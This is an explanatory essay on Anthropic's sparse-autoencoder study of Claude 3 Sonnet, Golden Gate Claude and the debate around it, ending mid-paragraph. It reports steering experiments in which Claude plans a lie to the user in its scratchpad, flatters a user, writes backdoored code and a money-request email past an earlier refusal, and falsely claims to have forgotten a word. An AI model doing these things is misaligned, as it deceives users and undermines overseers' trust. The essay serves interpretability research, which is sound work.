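# Zvi Mowshowitz on Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" and Golden Gate Claude

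## What did Anthropic find inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and how?

On 21 May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of the inner workings of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial language model. The researchers reported that they had picked millions of features out of the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes a text or an image. A feature is a direction in those numbers that tends to stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then let the public chat for 24 hours with a version of the model that kept bringing up the bridge. On 27 May Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both the paper and the chatbot in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024). Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, whose numbered roundups, such as *AI #70* from mid-2024,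 cover topics from image generators to regulation. He said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, that he had been thinking about AI for decades, but he reads technical papers as a well-informed outsider. He admits that his eyes glaze over at equations and recommends asking Claude for help with them.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

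A single neuron, meaning one of the numbers a network computes, is usually hard to interpret because unrelated inputs can make that number large. In a well-known vision model, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models are at least as hard to interpret.

Superposition is the leading explanation for why a single neuron looks like a jumble when someone studies it alone. According to this theory, a network represents each concept as a direction among its activations rather than as a single neuron. A space of ten thousand dimensions has room for only ten thousand directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are *almost* at right angles. By using these, a network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many concepts. Concepts whose directions overlap interfere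 with each other, but the interference stays low because any one sentence involves only a few concepts. Templeton and colleagues find the theory persuasive and useful, but admit that researchers have not tested it very much.

If the theory is right, the task is to recover the list of directions from the activations alone. This calls for dictionary learning, a general method of describing data as sums of a few items from a learned list. Eight months earlier, the same Anthropic team had done this for a tiny one-layer model, using a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used.

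### How the sparse autoencoder works

The researchers ran text through Claude and recorded activations from its residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the alternatives and takes less compute to work with. They recorded it halfway through the layers because they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. Mowshowitz correctly noted that they gave a reason for expecting this but didn't say whether they had tested it.

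Call one recorded set of activations x. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how much of each feature is present:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights for feature i, and bᵢ is a learned offset. Taking the maximum with zero is an operation called ReLU. It turns every negative result into zero, so that a feature is either absent or present in some positive amount. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each in its computed amount, plus a constant c:

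x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes every unit of feature used, which drives most of the amounts to zero, and Templeton and colleagues set its weight λ to 5. The formula above assumes directions of length one. The full version multiplies each amount by the length of its direction, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny amounts with very long directions. Mowshowitz explains the same equations and gets them essentially right, apart from calling λ "delta". He wonders about the ban on negative amounts, because a concept and its opposite may then each need a feature, but he thinks this would at most double the number of features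 needed.

A toy example shows what the sparsity penalty does. The model's activations have only two numbers, and the autoencoder's dictionary has three directions of length one: bridge (1, 0), San Francisco (0.6, 0.8) and fog (0, 1). Three concepts share two dimensions, which is a small case of superposition. Some sentence produces the activation (2.6, 0.8), which equals both 2 bridge + 1 San Francisco and 2.6 bridge + 0.8 fog. Both sums have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty separates them. It is 5 × (2 + 1) = 15 for the San Francisco version and 5 × (2.6 + 0.8) = 17 for the fog version, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the first. A sum of San Francisco and fog without any bridge would need a negative amount of fog, which ReLU rules out.

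The toy example is unrealistic because its activations are so small that the autoencoder could lower its loss further by outputting (0, 0), which has a squared error of 7.4 and no sparsity penalty. Anthropic first rescales the activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, which is probably in the thousands for a model like Sonnet. At that scale, outputting only zeros gives a high loss. A milder form of the problem remains. If we multiply the toy example by ten, the exact answer of 20 bridge + 10 San Francisco has a loss of 150, but the lowest loss, about 142, is at roughly 18.4 bridge + 8.4 San Francisco. The autoencoder finds the right concepts but understates both, which researchers call shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms their autoencoders.

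### What the dictionaries contained

Mowshowitz calls scaling the AI labs' "one weird trick", and Anthropic used it here. The team trained three autoencoders on the same layer of Claude. As they used more computing power, the loss fell along a smooth curve, much as it does when labs train language models.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Live features (approx.) | Features for San Francisco |
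|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

A dead feature is one that never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model processes. Because a larger share of its features are dead, the largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The activations rebuilt from each dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

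The features were often surprisingly abstract. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on mentions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another feature responds to errors in computer code. The researchers found it active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. A third responds to functions that perform addition. It is active on a function called "bar" if bar adds two numbers, even if only by calling another function that adds, but not if bar multiplies. There were also features for individual people, countries, positions in a list, and safety-relevant concepts such as deception.

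Features for similar concepts lie close together. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the one for the bridge, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Mowshowitz describes this as a distance between "neuron clusters", which isn't quite what the researchers measured. He may have taken the phrase from Anthropic's plain-language summary, which bases distance on "which neurons appeared in their activation patterns". "Scaling Monosemanticity" measures closeness as the cosine of the angle between two directions. In the toy case, that is 0.6 for bridge and San Francisco, 0.8 for San Francisco and fog, and 0 for bridge and fog. "Cluster" suggests a group of neurons that belong together, but a direction can use every number in the layer, and each number contributes to a great many directions. This is a slip in his summary rather than a misunderstanding, since he later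 correctly describes each feature as having a fixed vector.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how often it comes up. A dictionary becomes more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the text is about one over the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Mowshowitz's version, that a common enough concept will probably have a findable feature, is fair. He also wondered how many live features were left to find. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate, but they think it likely that they are orders of magnitude short, and that finding all the features in all the layers with present methods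 would take more computing power than training Claude did. When a concept has no feature of its own, other features can still contain the information, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Robert Huben, a co-author of one of the 2023 papers that introduced sparse autoencoders to language models, doubted whether a larger dictionary keeps the features a smaller one has found. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he took 22 safety-relevant features that Anthropic lists for the 1M dictionary, looked for counterparts in its list for the 34M one, and found 7. A commenter replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, which makes the count much weaker evidence.

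### How Anthropic tested the labels

Finding a feature does not reveal what it stands for, and there is no definitive list of the concepts inside a language model to check it against. The loss measures how well and how sparingly the dictionary rebuilds the activations, but the researchers concede that this is a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can understand. When they posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, they stated in the abstract that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

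Without such methods, they tested labels piecemeal, beginning with four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew about 1,000 activations for each and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, compare the text with the label on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the text was unrelated to the label, a 1 that the connection was vague or some distance away, a 2 that it was loose, and a 3 that the feature cleanly identified the concept. Scores were uniformly high for strong activations. Templeton and colleagues say it is difficult to measure rigorously whether a concept is present in a text. Mowshowitz didn't see why, since current models do it well and people can check them. He is surely right about bridges, but two careful readers might well disagree about whether a text contains "inner conflict", another feature the paper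 discusses.

Those scores show whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. The researchers offered only a basic check of the latter, in which the bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. Other features may do worse. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, doubted the label of a supposed Rwanda feature because it wasn't active at all on the word "Rwanda" in the examples he looked at.

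Mowshowitz was more worried about selection effects, which he called "an obvious danger". Three of the four opening examples are physical things, and the other is nearly as easy. "Scaling Monosemanticity" had already warned that the four were chosen for their simplicity and do not represent the rest. Mowshowitz also saw no claim that the team had taken random live features and consistently worked out what they were.

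Anthropic had done something close to this. The researchers took 100 random features and 100 random neurons, asked Claude 3 Opus to explain each one, and then had it use the explanation to predict activations it had not seen. Its predictions were significantly better for the features on average. The features also did better on the 0-to-3 scale, and when the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Mowshowitz mentions the comparison in a single line. But neurons are a low bar, since superposition predicts that each will respond to a mix of unrelated things. His complaint also still holds on a narrower point, because an average score doesn't show what share of the features anyone could correctly name.

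Mowshowitz softens this criticism later in the post. One of the authors had assured him that the team did not cherry-pick, and Anthropic had put 3,000 random features online, 1,000 from each dictionary. He takes this as evidence that the findings are more robust than the highlighted examples alone would suggest. The random features are stronger evidence than the assurance because any reader can inspect them, but someone would still have to assess them to calculate a success rate.

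### What a weak activation means

For the four chosen features, Mowshowitz concluded that the match with the concept was "essentially total" at strong activations and "substantial even when the activation is weak", and that the misses often came from related concepts. Huben drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same graph. He argued that when the bridge feature is active, it is usually only weakly active, and that in the typical case Claude 3 Opus had scored the text as irrelevant to the bridge. Judging by eye, he estimated that under 10% of activations deserve the label, and he compared calling it the Golden Gate Bridge feature to calling water "the drowning liquid". Burget had reached a similar view eleven days earlier. He would trust a feature only above about 0.3 or 0.4 on the graph's scale of activation strength, and he noted that few activations are that strong.

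Huben has the better reading of the graph, even if his percentage is rough. His point is easy to miss because the paper devotes so much space to the strongest examples, which are rare. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features become less specific as they weaken, but argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. Both sides can be right. If a hypothetical feature is active 90 times at a strength of 0.05 and 10 times at 0.8, and its label fits only the stronger activations, the label covers 10% of the occasions but 64% of the total activation.

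How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. It matters less when someone forces the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, as Anthropic did in one experiment, because the label is reliable for strong activations. Huben's example is an alarm that shuts an AI down whenever the code-error feature is active too often. If the alarm responded to weak activations, it would go off on good code, but a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

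## What happened when features were turned up or down?

A label based on the texts where a feature is active shows only a correlation. A feature could be reliably active on lies, for instance, without affecting what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues therefore also clamped features, holding them at chosen values while Claude was running, and watched what happened to its answers. They call this feature steering.

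### How clamping works

The researchers split each set of middle-layer activations x into the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ and the error x − x̂, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Inside the reconstruction they replace one feature's amount fᵢ with a chosen value v. They then add the error back unaltered and let the remaining layers work from the result. For a direction dᵢ of length one, everything else cancels and the new activation is

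x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

They do this at every token of every input. Without the error term, Claude would lose much information unrelated to the chosen feature.

The toy sentence from earlier had the activation (2.6, 0.8), which the autoencoder decomposed into 2 bridge + 1 San Francisco. If the highest value observed for the bridge feature is 3, clamping it to ten times that gives 30 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (30.6, 0.8). The San Francisco part is unchanged, but the bridge part is now much larger. A sentence purely about fog, with the activation (0, 1), would change to (30, 1), so it would also be mostly about the bridge. The feature can also be set to a negative value, though the encoder never produces one. Clamping it to minus two times its maximum would change the first sentence's activation to (−5.4, 0.8).

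Templeton and colleagues give each setting as a multiple of the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training data, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. At around 100 in either direction, Claude usually broke down and might repeat a single token forever. However, they typically had to set a feature outside its observed range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because several related features are normally active together, while clamping changes only one. A result at 10 times the maximum is much stronger evidence of what a feature can do at that setting than of what it does at normal values.

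The two usual ways to change a chatbot's behaviour are system prompts and fine-tuning. A system prompt is text that the model reads before the conversation, such as an instruction to pretend to be a bridge. Fine-tuning trains the model on new examples, which changes its weights. Clamping changes the model's activations and leaves the text and weights alone, so Claude returns to normal as soon as someone removes the clamp. Anthropic described clamping as "a precise, surgical change", which is a fair description of the operation but less fair of some of the resulting behaviour.

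### Golden Gate Claude

With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped at 10 times its maximum, Claude started to identify itself as the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually answered that it was an AI model and had none. Anthropic reported that with the feature clamped, it answered "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". Clamping the transit infrastructure feature at 5 times its maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers had chosen the labels by looking at texts where the features were active, then intervened in conversations where the features were inactive. The match between label and behaviour is therefore better evidence for the labels than more examples of such texts would have been.

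Later that week Anthropic put a clamped version on its website for anyone to try, with a notice that users should not expect reasonable responses. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, reported that the first name it suggested for a pet pelican was Golden Gate, because of the bird's "striking orange color". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels called for a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step required a hot air balloon or a helicopter. It was still recognizably a recipe, with a list of ingredients, numbered steps and sound advice to melt the chocolate over a low heat.

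The demo's 24 hours had already passed when Mowshowitz wrote in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* that readers could chat with the model "for a limited time".

Mowshowitz reports that "a great time was had by all", and most of the reactions he collected were positive. Kevin Roose, who covered the paper for The New York Times, wrote that he loved Golden Gate Claude. Roon, a pseudonymous poster, thought artificial general intelligence should be like this, with strange obsessions and a voice like creaking metal, but extremely competent. Another user, Jskf, thought the clamp broke the model too much, because the model misread questions as well as steering conversations towards the bridge. Jskf wanted a slider to control the clamp's strength. Mowshowitz also mentions that some people found it a little disturbing to distort Claude's behaviour like this, but he doesn't say who they were or develop the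 point.

Huben doubted the bridge label, but in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* he agreed that the paper and the demo had shown what the feature means at very high levels. He also counted the tenfold setting among the ways Anthropic "writes around" the problem with the label. He has a point, since setting the feature to 10 times its maximum can't show what it means when its activation is near zero.

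### The safety-relevant features

Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on features for concepts with some link to possible harm. They generally showed one example for each feature, next to Claude's normal answer.

| Feature | Setting (× maximum) | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a program with a buffer overflow |
| Code errors | 3 | Reported an error in a correct program |
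| Code errors | −5 | Ignored a bug and gave the output of the corrected program |
| Gender bias awareness | 5 | Used only female pronouns for a nurse and discussed the history of the profession |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Flattered a user who claimed to have coined an old saying |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000 |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and self-reproach |
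| AI assistant | −2 | Claimed to be a person |

Turning up the unsafe code feature made Claude write mistakes that a programmer could easily make. Claude had to copy the text "Hello, World!" into a newly reserved block of memory. The text has 13 characters, but the programming language C adds a hidden marker at the end, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Claude normally reserved 14, but with the feature turned up it reserved 13, so the copy ran past the end of the block. It also forgot to release the memory afterwards. With the feature for backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system, turned up, Claude wrote a backdoor and named a variable "socket_backdoor". The unsafe code feature is also active on images of people getting past security measures, and the backdoor feature on images of hidden cameras and jewelry with a USB drive inside.

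When the researchers turned the code error feature down to a negative value and added the prompt symbol that marks a new line of code, Claude rewrote the buggy program without the bug. They admit that this depended on the details of the prompt. Mowshowitz thought it sounded useful if somebody could make it reliable.

In the test of the sycophantic praise feature, the user claimed to have come up with the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the phrase is old and well known. When the feature was turned up, Claude called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would go down in history.

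Anthropic's plain-language summary slightly misdescribes the scam email example. It says that Claude normally refuses to write a scam email and that the clamp overcomes the refusal. In the paper's example, the user requests only an email asking someone to send money. Normal Claude refused because this would be unethical and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason, though many people have one. The clamp overrode an overcautious refusal, and the experiment would have been stronger with a plainly criminal request.

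When Templeton and colleagues turned a feature for hatred and slurs up to 20 times its maximum, Claude wrote a racist screed, called itself "a deplorable bot" that "should be eliminated from the internet", and then started again. They found this unnerving, both for the abuse and for what looked like "an internal conflict of sorts". Mowshowitz loved the detail, which he hadn't instinctively predicted but thought made sense given how Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. It may happen because the clamp holds only one direction in the middle of the network, so Claude still reads what it has just written, and the parts of it that learned to condemn slurs still work. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean Claude would say racist things in normal operation, since they were forcing it to do something its training had taught it to resist. The result is a better reason to feel uneasy about steering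 than the pretzel recipe is, although the self-reproach is evidence about Claude's training and not about whether it suffers.

Mowshowitz considered the features for deception, power-seeking and manipulation the most important group to understand. It includes two with alarming names, one for biding time and hiding strength and one for treacherous turns, AI safety's term for when an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it no longer needs them. The strongest examples of both are almost entirely about people. The treacherous-turn feature activates on a complaint about a company that adds advertisements once it dominates its market, and on a warning that prosecutors may break their word after a confession. The feature for biding time activates on passages about a man who nursed a grievance for nearly ten years and an army too weak to attack.

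The example of steering in this group is the secrecy feature. With it turned up to 5 times its maximum, Claude used its scratchpad, a space for reasoning before it answers, to plan a lie to the user. Mowshowitz found the way Claude talks to itself there "almost charming", as if it were narrating for a very slow audience. He also wrote that turning up these features makes Claude engage in the associated behaviours. The researchers say much the same in general terms, but they give no example of a treacherous turn or of biding time, so there is less evidence for the claim about those two than about secrecy.

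In ordinary text, the AI assistant feature activates on dialogue and the idea of an assistant. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it helps represent the assistant character Claude plays. When they set it to minus two times its maximum activation and asked Claude who it was, Claude answered that it was a person who was there to help.

The researchers also looked at which features became active when someone asked Claude about itself, such as how it felt. To remove features that respond to any question, they discarded those that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, being trapped, saying "I'm fine" without meaning it, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Mowshowitz passed on another from a poster called Rivers Have Wings, for characters in a story who realize they are fictional. The researchers warn against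 reading malice or consciousness into this. Claude might use emotion features to say that it has no emotions, or the feature for a threatening AI to explain that its training made it harmless.

### Asking Claude to forget a word

In one experiment, steering replaced a false answer with a true one. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and without steering it claimed to have done so. This was false, because a model like Claude can't delete part of a conversation on request. The word stays in the text the model uses to write its next answer.

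Templeton and colleagues looked at which features were active just before Claude's final response and found one that typically activates on text about people facing internal conflicts or dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word it had been asked to forget and explained that it couldn't forget information. Turning up a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

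Mowshowitz found the example "strange and off" because he thought Claude should go along with a request to forget, and that doing so wasn't deception in need of correction. The researcher Davidad pointed out that the default answer was obviously dishonest. Mowshowitz conceded that "he's right", but added that it was the kind of dishonesty found in a social fiction or a game. He came to think the case was more enlightening than a truly harmful behaviour would have been, because it showed concepts affecting one another and causing what he called "splash damage".

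Davidad is right about the default answer, but Mowshowitz's discomfort is partly justified. Claude could have been both honest and considerate by saying that it couldn't erase the word but wouldn't mention it again. Instead, the clamped model repeated the word the user had asked it to forget. Honesty only required Claude to drop the false claim. The steering made the answer more accurate but probably less like what the user wanted.

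This evidence also does not justify treating the internal-conflict feature as a lie detector. The researchers describe the experiment as a case study with one simple prompt, and they do not report how often the feature is active when Claude is telling the truth. It may be active then too, since honest answers to hard questions presumably involve dilemmas.

### Why deception features have to exist

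Mowshowitz's main response to the safety-relevant features was that they are no cause for alarm. He wrote that they "have to exist," because a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and people constantly deceive, flatter and scheme, or think about others who do. In a detective story, for example, what the murderer tells the police differs from what the murderer knows, and a model that can't keep the two apart will do badly at predicting the next line. Mowshowitz also argued that nobody could train an ordinary language model on text without deception in it, though he allowed an exception for something like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

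Templeton and colleagues give nearly the same explanation. They write that Claude's training data surely included countless stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots, so they would expect training to encourage these features. Their longer list of safety-relevant features supports this, since it includes villainous plots to take over the world and the game Universal Paperclips, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

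The argument is convincing, but it proves a little less than Mowshowitz suggests. It shows that a good predictor needs information about deception, but a model could spread that information over many features instead of putting it along one direction that an autoencoder can find. The argument also doesn't show that the feature for recognizing a behaviour will produce it. Mowshowitz thought that this dual role shouldn't surprise anyone either, at least in a model of Sonnet's level whose developers had not yet put optimization pressure on its internals. But a network could in principle use separate features to recognize flattery and to flatter, so the clamping experiments were needed to show that in Claude one feature is involved in both.

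"Scaling Monosemanticity" cautions that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The texts that activate the deception features are evidence that Claude knows about lies. The secrecy experiment is evidence that it is capable of lying, when a feature is pushed well beyond anything in the autoencoder's training data. The main example of Claude actually saying something untrue without a clamp is its claim to have forgotten a word, which is a very mild lie. Anthropic made the same distinction about sycophancy, writing that the feature means only that Claude could be sycophantic, and that the research had added no new capabilities to the model. Mowshowitz didn't think the repeated warnings were necessary, though he could see why the researchers gave them. They were probably wise, because many people who came across a feature called "treacherous turns"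 would not know, as he did, why a chatbot would contain it.

Templeton and colleagues also say they have not shown any feature to be *actually* useful for safety, only that many seem *plausibly* useful. They consider the interesting question to be when the features are active, and one of their results shows why a feature's name alone is a poor guide. They asked Claude for instructions for making methamphetamine and estimated which features contributed most to its starting a refusal with "I cannot". The top one was a general feature for harm, which responds to texts about drugs, violence, slurs and abuse. Someone who switched off every feature with an ugly label would probably switch off this one too, and might get a model that was more willing to help with such requests.

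## Was the method new, and has it proved useful?

For many people, Golden Gate Claude was the first sign that anyone could steer a language model from the inside, but researchers had been doing it for years. The usual tool is a steering vector. Someone records a model's activations on texts that show a concept and on texts that don't, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v, and adds some multiple of it while the model runs:

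x′ = x + αv

Clamping a feature, like using a steering vector, adds a multiple of a direction, though the multiple varies from token to token so that the feature always ends up at the chosen value. The two methods get their directions differently. To make a steering vector, people start with a concept and look for its direction. An SAE produces millions of directions, and people then have to work out what they mean.

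Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this history, tracing steering back to work on image generators. They say their own experiments differ because nobody chose the features' concepts in advance and because Sonnet is much larger than the models researchers usually steer. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, praised the scale and the abstract features but called the result "a difference in degree not kind". He thought critics who dismissed it as "steering with extra steps" were mostly reacting to excited people who had never heard of steering.

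John Pressman, another commenter, thought the dismissal missed the main benefit. He argued that training a steering vector imposes the researcher's own concepts on the model, which is fine for control but reveals little about the concepts the model uses by itself. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed this view and also agreed with Nanda that many people didn't know the earlier work. The two positions are compatible, since steering was old but a list of millions of concepts from a commercial model was new. However, using an SAE also imposes assumptions, namely that concepts are straight directions and that only a few are present at once. Templeton and colleagues themselves find it plausible that some concepts have a more complicated shape.

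### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, cared less about novelty than about whether SAEs were better than the tools engineers already had. On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the paper came out, he listed ten things it might do and gave each a probability. Mowshowitz reprinted the list and Casper's later verdict in the LessWrong copy of his review, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*.

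| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people inspect what activates a feature | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| Give a proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune through features and beat cheap existing methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Strip out abilities that the SAE's training data didn't exercise | 20% | No | −0.20 |
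| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a new bug absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detect unusual inputs from their reconstruction error | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Train the model to withstand attacks on its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.74** |

Under Casper's scoring rule, the paper gains 1 − p points for doing something he had given probability p, and loses p points for not doing it. The three successes add only 0.26 points because he had expected them, and the seven failures subtract exactly 1, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the sum of his probabilities, 3.74, which is the number he expected it to do.

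Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, and it did, but only slightly. If we treat the ten events as independent, his probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen. The actual pattern of outcomes was the single most likely one, and it scores −0.74. That shortfall is unremarkable, because the standard deviation of the number of successes was about 1. The list is better evidence for Casper's view than the score, because he had said before publication where the paper would probably stop.

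### Why he wanted baselines

Casper pointed out that earlier interpretability papers had already done the first three things on his list. For most of the others, he wanted an SAE to compete with an existing tool. If Anthropic used an SAE to remove a harmful behaviour, for example, he wanted to know whether screening the training data would have worked as well. If an SAE could detect strange inputs, he wanted it to do so better than an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty.

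Casper also wanted researchers to choose the task before looking at the features. He called the hand-picked experiments "streetlight" edits, meaning that they were chosen because good results were easy to find there. Anthropic found a clear feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and then showed that it had a clear effect. An engineer starts with a behaviour to change, and needs to know how often the dictionary will contain a feature that changes it. Casper suggested taking a random sample of the edits in an existing paper on MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts stored in a model, and attempting the same edits with SAEs.

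This is a strong argument. A researcher who must work through somebody else's list can't leave out the failures. Even the largest dictionary lacks features for some London boroughs, which suggests there might have been many failures. Golden Gate Claude also raises the question of whether a system prompt could have produced the same obsession with less effort. Templeton and colleagues say they haven't rigorously tested their features against other steering methods, and that they wanted to show that the features have the expected effects, not to improve steering. Casper also questioned Anthropic's motives, but his argument about usefulness doesn't depend on that.

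### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz called Casper's criticism "a useful directional corrective" for people who had become overexcited, but thought it held the paper to an unreasonable standard. Casper was asking whether the technique beats the alternatives in practice, while Anthropic was asking whether it works and what it can do. Mowshowitz would have liked to see the missing results and thought the repair of a known harmful behaviour came closest to belonging in the paper, but he accepted that "at some point you need to ship".

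That is a good defence of a single paper but a less convincing one of a research programme, because Casper's complaint was that Anthropic kept publishing demonstrations without going on to the comparisons. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He noted that the paper's list of limitations left out, among other things, whether any of this was useful in practice, though he allowed that the question might be beyond the paper's scope.

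His reason for optimism was that a dictionary is mostly a fixed cost. Suppose that training one costs F, finding a feature in it costs c, and building a separate detector for one concept costs p. The dictionary is cheaper once the number of concepts exceeds

F / (p − c)

If training an SAE cost as much as building 4,500 detectors, and finding each feature cost a tenth as much as building a detector, the two approaches would break even at 5,000 concepts. SAEs would be cheaper for finding more concepts than that in one model. This assumes that each feature exists and works as well as the detector would, which Casper wanted someone to test.

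In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues compared their features with linear probes, which are directions that researchers find from labelled examples. They computed each probe from the same few prompts they had used to locate the feature, subtracting the model's activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases they couldn't steer Claude with them as expected, even where steering with the feature had worked.

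The probes were at a disadvantage because, with only one positive and one negative example, the difference in activations between them reflects everything that separates the two texts, including topic and phrasing. A dictionary has already learned features from a huge amount of text, so it needs an example only to find the right one. The researchers acknowledge that their result applies when examples are scarce, and that it "remains to be seen" whether this is a compelling advantage in practice.

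Mowshowitz was also impressed that an SAE can find something nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that the internal-conflict feature would be active when Claude claimed to forget a word. They also cite Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that meant "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but the model was tracking whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Dictionary learning would not have started from the wrong assumption, but it might not have found the right answer either. The paper cites a 2024 report in which, according to its title, SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT.

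### Two forecasts

Mowshowitz made two predictions that can be checked against later evidence. He guessed that steering would be "absolutely super practically useful on many levels", and he expected most of the achievements Casper said were missing to happen within a year.

Mowshowitz had many ideas for steering. Users could have sliders for brevity and humour, and could set sycophancy to a negative value. Game designers could build characters and spells out of features. Another program could read a question, work out which features would improve the answer and adjust them before the model replied. He was also excited about using features to analyse text without steering. People could check a recorded meeting for the emotions it contained, or practise a conversation and get feedback on what they were conveying. Because the model computes its activations anyway, he thought this information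 would come "essentially 'for free'" once the dictionary had been trained. He ended his list of ideas by warning that one might be creating a monster. Davidad, who had been optimistic about steering for over a year, expected it to matter as much as system prompts within a few years.

Mowshowitz set up a Manifold prediction market for the forecast about Casper's list, titled *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. A YES resolution required public evidence by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market's probability was 16% before it resolved. At the end of May, Mowshowitz wrote "I am presuming this did not occur" and allowed a short time for objections. The market resolved NO on 2 June.

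The market was stricter than Mowshowitz's forecast. Three of the ten had already happened, so the market's threshold of eight required five of the remaining seven, while the forecast of "most" required only four. Mowshowitz could therefore have been right even though the market's answer was NO. That answer also rests on a presumption instead of an item-by-item count, and only 18 people traded. Still, the forecast was probably wrong, since nobody seems to have made a convincing case for five, and the best-known tests from that year give little reason to think there were four.

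### What the later tests found

According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars had gone into interpretability, but by 2024–2025 everyone was "back to feeling confused and miserable". This was partly because researchers had started running the comparisons Casper wanted.

In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published AxBench, a benchmark for steering and for detecting concepts. They tested public SAEs on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. The 500 concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own features, so each concept had a feature that was at least labelled as matching it. For steering, another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was.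 The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so a fluent answer about bridges that ignored the user's question would score zero.

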